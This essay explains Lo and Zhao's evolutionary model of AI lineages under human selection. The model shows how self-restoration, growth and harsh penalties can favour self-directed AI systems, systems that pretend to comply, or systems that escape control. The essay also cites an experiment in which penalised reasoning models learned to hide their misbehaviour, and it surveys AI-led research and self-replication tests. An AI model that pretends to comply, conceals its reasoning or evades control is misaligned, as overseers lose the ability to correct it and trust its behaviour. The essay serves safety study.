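At an accuracy of 0.9, leakage reduces the hedge of 0.40 by about 0.12. Self-restoration at a fifth of human capacity reduces it by another 0.245, leaving almost nothing. Once self-restoration reaches about 41% of human capacity, no degree of alignment is advantageous, even with perfect targeting.

Small rewards greatly increase the favoured share. At an accuracy of 0.9 and without self-restoration, a reward worth 3% of normal earnings raises it from 0.28 to about 0.65, and a reward of 6.25% raises it to 1. This is the model's most hopeful result, because customers already pay for AI systems that help them. But customers may reward friendliness more accurately than honesty.

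### How the incentive can disappear

A lineage could spend its money on backup hardware instead of on people. At an accuracy of 0.9, an instance that spends 5% of its earnings on helping gains an average of 0.8*H* successors after a shock. If spending the same 5% on the lineage's own backups gives more protection than that, selection favours the backups, the aligned share drops straight to zero, and people no longer benefit from what the lineage spends on protection.

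Growth alone can have the same effect, because people may have to divide a fixed capacity for restoration among more instances. If a lineage can restore itself at 5% of human capacity, the favoured share at an accuracy of 0.9 is about 0.22. After the AI population has grown about 4.5 times, each instance gets so little human help that the share falls to zero, even though no AI system has become better at restoring itself. Lo and Zhao prove that the loss is permanent if AI can keep growing without people. If it can't, shocks keep reducing the population, and alignment may return.

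People may also stop distinguishing between helpful and self-directed systems. Checking how an AI system behaves takes effort, but people who don't check may also benefit from better-behaved AI. If careful people gain nothing extra, they do worse than people who support systems at random, and selection among people eliminates the careful ones. Even if they do gain something extra, selection favours alignment only if there are enough of them. If careful people judge systems correctly 90% of the time and everyone else does so 50% of the time, careful people must make about 69% of the decisions before selection favours any alignment.

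The mechanism is more plausible for institutions than for genes. People don't inherit a fixed habit of auditing AI, and a government can tax everyone to pay for auditors. But a company that pays for careful checks may still lose business to one that doesn't, as in the race between laboratories.

Reliable AI could also weaken people's control over it. In another part of the model, people who stay able to manage without AI reproduce less but are protected when AI systems fail. If this independence reduces reproduction by 30% and AI systems fail in 15% of human generations, selection favours independence half the time. If they fail in only 3% of generations, selection favours it a tenth of the time. Lo and Zhao assume that people's power to penalise AI systems shrinks in proportion.

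### Some alignment may be too little

Selection favours the aligned share that is best for the lineage, which may not be enough for people. In the model, aligned activity adds to human population growth and self-directed activity reduces it. Both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If their strength has no upper limit, and a self-directed action does as much harm as an aligned one does good, at least half of all AI activity eventually has to be aligned. No share in the results table is that high. If an aligned action does twice as much good as a self-directed one does harm, a third is enough, but only perfect targeting produces a share that high.

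Falling short does not always lead to human extinction. As people become fewer, each shock does more damage to an AI population that cannot restore itself, so that population shrinks and does less harm. Lo and Zhao prove that, under their assumptions, it cannot drive humanity extinct. This limit does not apply to an AI population that can outgrow people without their help.

Luck also matters when a larger human population can restore more AI instances. In 52% of 1,000 simulations that began from the same point, alignment rose above the required level within ten human generations. In one run, five shocks in the first human generation held AI back while people multiplied, and both populations then grew. In another run, which had only one early shock, AI spread before alignment had risen far enough, and the human population declined towards zero.

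### Penalties that reward pretence

While people still control copying, they can limit the replication of systems they judge to be self-directed. In Lo and Zhao's example, helping reduces a system's number of successors by 10%, pretending to help reduces it by 15% and escaping human control reduces it by 20%. Evaluators misjudge 10% of compliant systems and 10% of openly self-directed ones. The table shows how many successors each type leaves, compared with a self-directed system that faces no penalty.

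| Successors lost when judged self-directed | Openly self-directed | Compliant | Pretends to help | Escapes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Openly self-directed |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Pretends to help |

Compliant systems win only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty doesn't deter self-direction. A stronger one hurts compliant systems whenever evaluators misjudge them, while systems that pretend to comply avoid it.

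Better evaluation removes the upper limit on the penalty, so this is not an argument for mild penalties in general. If evaluators misjudge only 5% of systems, compliance wins under any penalty above about 11%. But if pretending takes less effort than helping, no penalty makes compliance win.

Lo and Zhao also cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. When the researchers heavily penalised misbehaviour that showed in this reasoning, the models kept misbehaving but learned to hide it.

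### What happens when control ends

Breeding can change which lineages are common when people lose control over copying, but not which ones grow fastest afterwards. Suppose people then support AI systems at random, and a fully aligned lineage produces 5% fewer copies per generation than a fully self-directed one. After 50 generations, the ratio of aligned to self-directed systems would fall to about 8% of its starting value. If breeders had eliminated every fully self-directed variant, the least helpful remaining variant would take over until an even less helpful one appeared.

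The decline can be slow enough for people to live their whole lives among mostly helpful AI systems and wrongly conclude that control is no longer necessary. Lo and Zhao simulated populations that had evolved under penalties and rewards, then removed both. With 50 AI generations to each human generation, the average aligned share stayed at 0.87 or higher over the first human generation. It typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to its long-run values, which were 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38 in the three cases.

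A slow decline also leaves time to improve targeting, but the longer people wait, the rarer the aligned lineages become and the longer they take to recover.

### Doubts about the assumptions

The insurance argument requires people to restore instances one at a time, according to what each has done. In practice, a developer who repairs a faulty model restarts all its copies, whether or not they helped anyone. People would then have to judge each lineage by its overall record, and selection would probably favour lineages with records just good enough to get them restored.

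The model also assumes that instances of a lineage choose independently. Copies with the same weights may well all make the same choice, and the lineage then loses the protection of a mix of choices. Lo and Zhao also solve that case, and find that selection favours either full alignment or none. With *p* = 0.02, *c* = 0.05, no rewards and no self-restoration, it favours full alignment if the targeting accuracy is above about 0.925 and none if it is below. At an accuracy of 0.9, the favoured share is 0.28 when instances choose independently and zero when they all make the same choice.

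Nobody knows how often shocks occur. Lo and Zhao say there is no record of failures that match their definition, under which a shock eliminates every instance that nobody restores. The result also depends on the length of a generation. A 2% chance of a shock per year is about 0.5% per quarter, so with quarterly generations and the same 5% cost, the most alignment that restoration alone can sustain falls from 0.40 to about 0.10.

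To test how sensitive the results are to the parameters, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations from ranges they considered illustrative. With no rewards and no self-restoration, selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in 2.4% of them. With rewards worth 20% of normal earnings, it did so in 36.4%. With more frequent shocks, more accurate targeting, a lower cost of helping and a lower required share, the figure rose to 99.7%. They warn that these percentages are not probabilities for the real world.

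Most of the results also assume that AI populations adjust immediately to the share that selection favours. In the example with perfect targeting, the lineage with 40% alignment grows only about 1.2% faster per generation than the fully aligned one. It would need about 190 generations, or roughly 50 to 190 years, to gain a tenfold advantage. AI systems that anticipate selection could change their behaviour much sooner, and they might also influence the people who evaluate them. The model leaves out such planning, so it can be used to identify incentives but not to predict when AI systems would respond to them.

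### Who controls variation and copying now

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* assumes that AI systems design their successors while people allocate the computing power. The industry seems to be moving towards this arrangement, judging by laboratories' own figures. In June, Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase.

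Directing research is a larger role than writing code. Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "led" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

These figures are self-reported. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had its own model, Claude, investigate how staff did them, and had a separate Claude model rate the level of automation. An outside review of an earlier Anthropic report gives some reason for caution. METR (2026) concluded that the report, published in February on the risks of automated research, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because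 a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence.

OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though one said an agent had suggested important ones. The article also gives a success rate of 29% for building environments in which to train and test models. Those environments determine which behaviour training rewards, so as this rate rises, AI systems will affect the criteria for selection as well as the variants being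 selected.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that people also decide which systems to develop and deploy. But they rely on AI to monitor those systems. Raj reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any time in August. Its monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passed about 50 of them to people. In terms of Lo and Zhao's model, people's targeting accuracy increasingly depends on how accurate AI monitors are.

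Copying has changed less. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI systems for the skills this requires. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that the institute's measure of these skills rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but the institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication.

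Those tests measure skill under controlled conditions. They don't show that a system could pay for its own hardware for years or recover from a shock while people tried to stop it, which is closer to what self-restoration means in the model. Whether restoration can sustain alignment depends largely on the ratio between AI's capacity to restore itself and people's capacity to restore it, and no one has published a figure for that ratio.

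Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says of an AI system that designs and develops its successor without human help, "We are not there yet". Such a system could still leave copying to people, and a much less capable system could copy itself without being able to improve on its own design.

### Whether competition leaves room for what people value

In Lo and Zhao's model, alignment survives when it gives a lineage some advantage. People also value things that may give none, such as art, leisure and kindness to strangers. Whether these could survive endless competition is disputed.

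The pessimistic argument relies on compounding. Suppose two lineages each start with half of all resources. If one spends 2% of its resources per generation on things it values for their own sake and the other reinvests everything, the first holds about 12% of the total after 100 generations and about 0.004% after 500.

Patient AI systems might avoid this loss by reinvesting all their resources now and waiting until later to pursue what they value. Their values would then not put them at a disadvantage during the competition. But this plan works only if their distant successors still share those values, and making sure of that takes resources too. A lineage that doesn't care what its successors value can skip the checks and try riskier designs, so competition might favour such lineages.

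Some people expect advanced AI systems to preserve their goals across successors by storing them in a separate component and copying it exactly. It would then be easy to check that a successor had the same goals. In current models, whatever guides behaviour is spread across the weights, so it is uncertain whether their successors could work this way. Making no effort to preserve goals is also risky, because a lineage whose successors differ too much from it may lose the traits that made it successful. Competition may then favour values that change slowly.

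Optimists can also point out that competition produced human values. Friendship, curiosity and love for children all developed in animals under strong selection. This refutes the claim that competition always destroys such values, but it's weak evidence that AI systems would keep them. People love their children partly because human infants die without care, which copied programs don't need.

A lineage can also lose most of its share without disappearing. If a lineage that reinvests everything grows by 10% per generation, one that diverts 2% to other things grows by 7.8%. After 100 generations, the second lineage has about 1,800 times the resources it started with, even though its share has fallen to 12%. It can devote far more to art than before, as long as total resources keep growing and its larger rival doesn't take what it has. If total resources are fixed, a smaller share leaves it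 with less than it started with. The dispute therefore depends partly on physical limits to growth and on whether weaker parties can keep their property.

Early choices could also have lasting effects, much as animals still have body plans that are hundreds of millions of years old despite hard competition. Starting numbers can decide which traits win, as with the agents that had to make up a third of the population before they could spread. Systems that reward each other for honesty might keep dishonest newcomers out for a long time.

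A single authority that controlled all copying could end open competition and protect things that bring no competitive advantage. But its departments and AI systems would still compete for budgets and influence, so selection would continue inside it. If the authority suppressed that competition too, nothing would remove its failing parts, and it might decay until it lost control.
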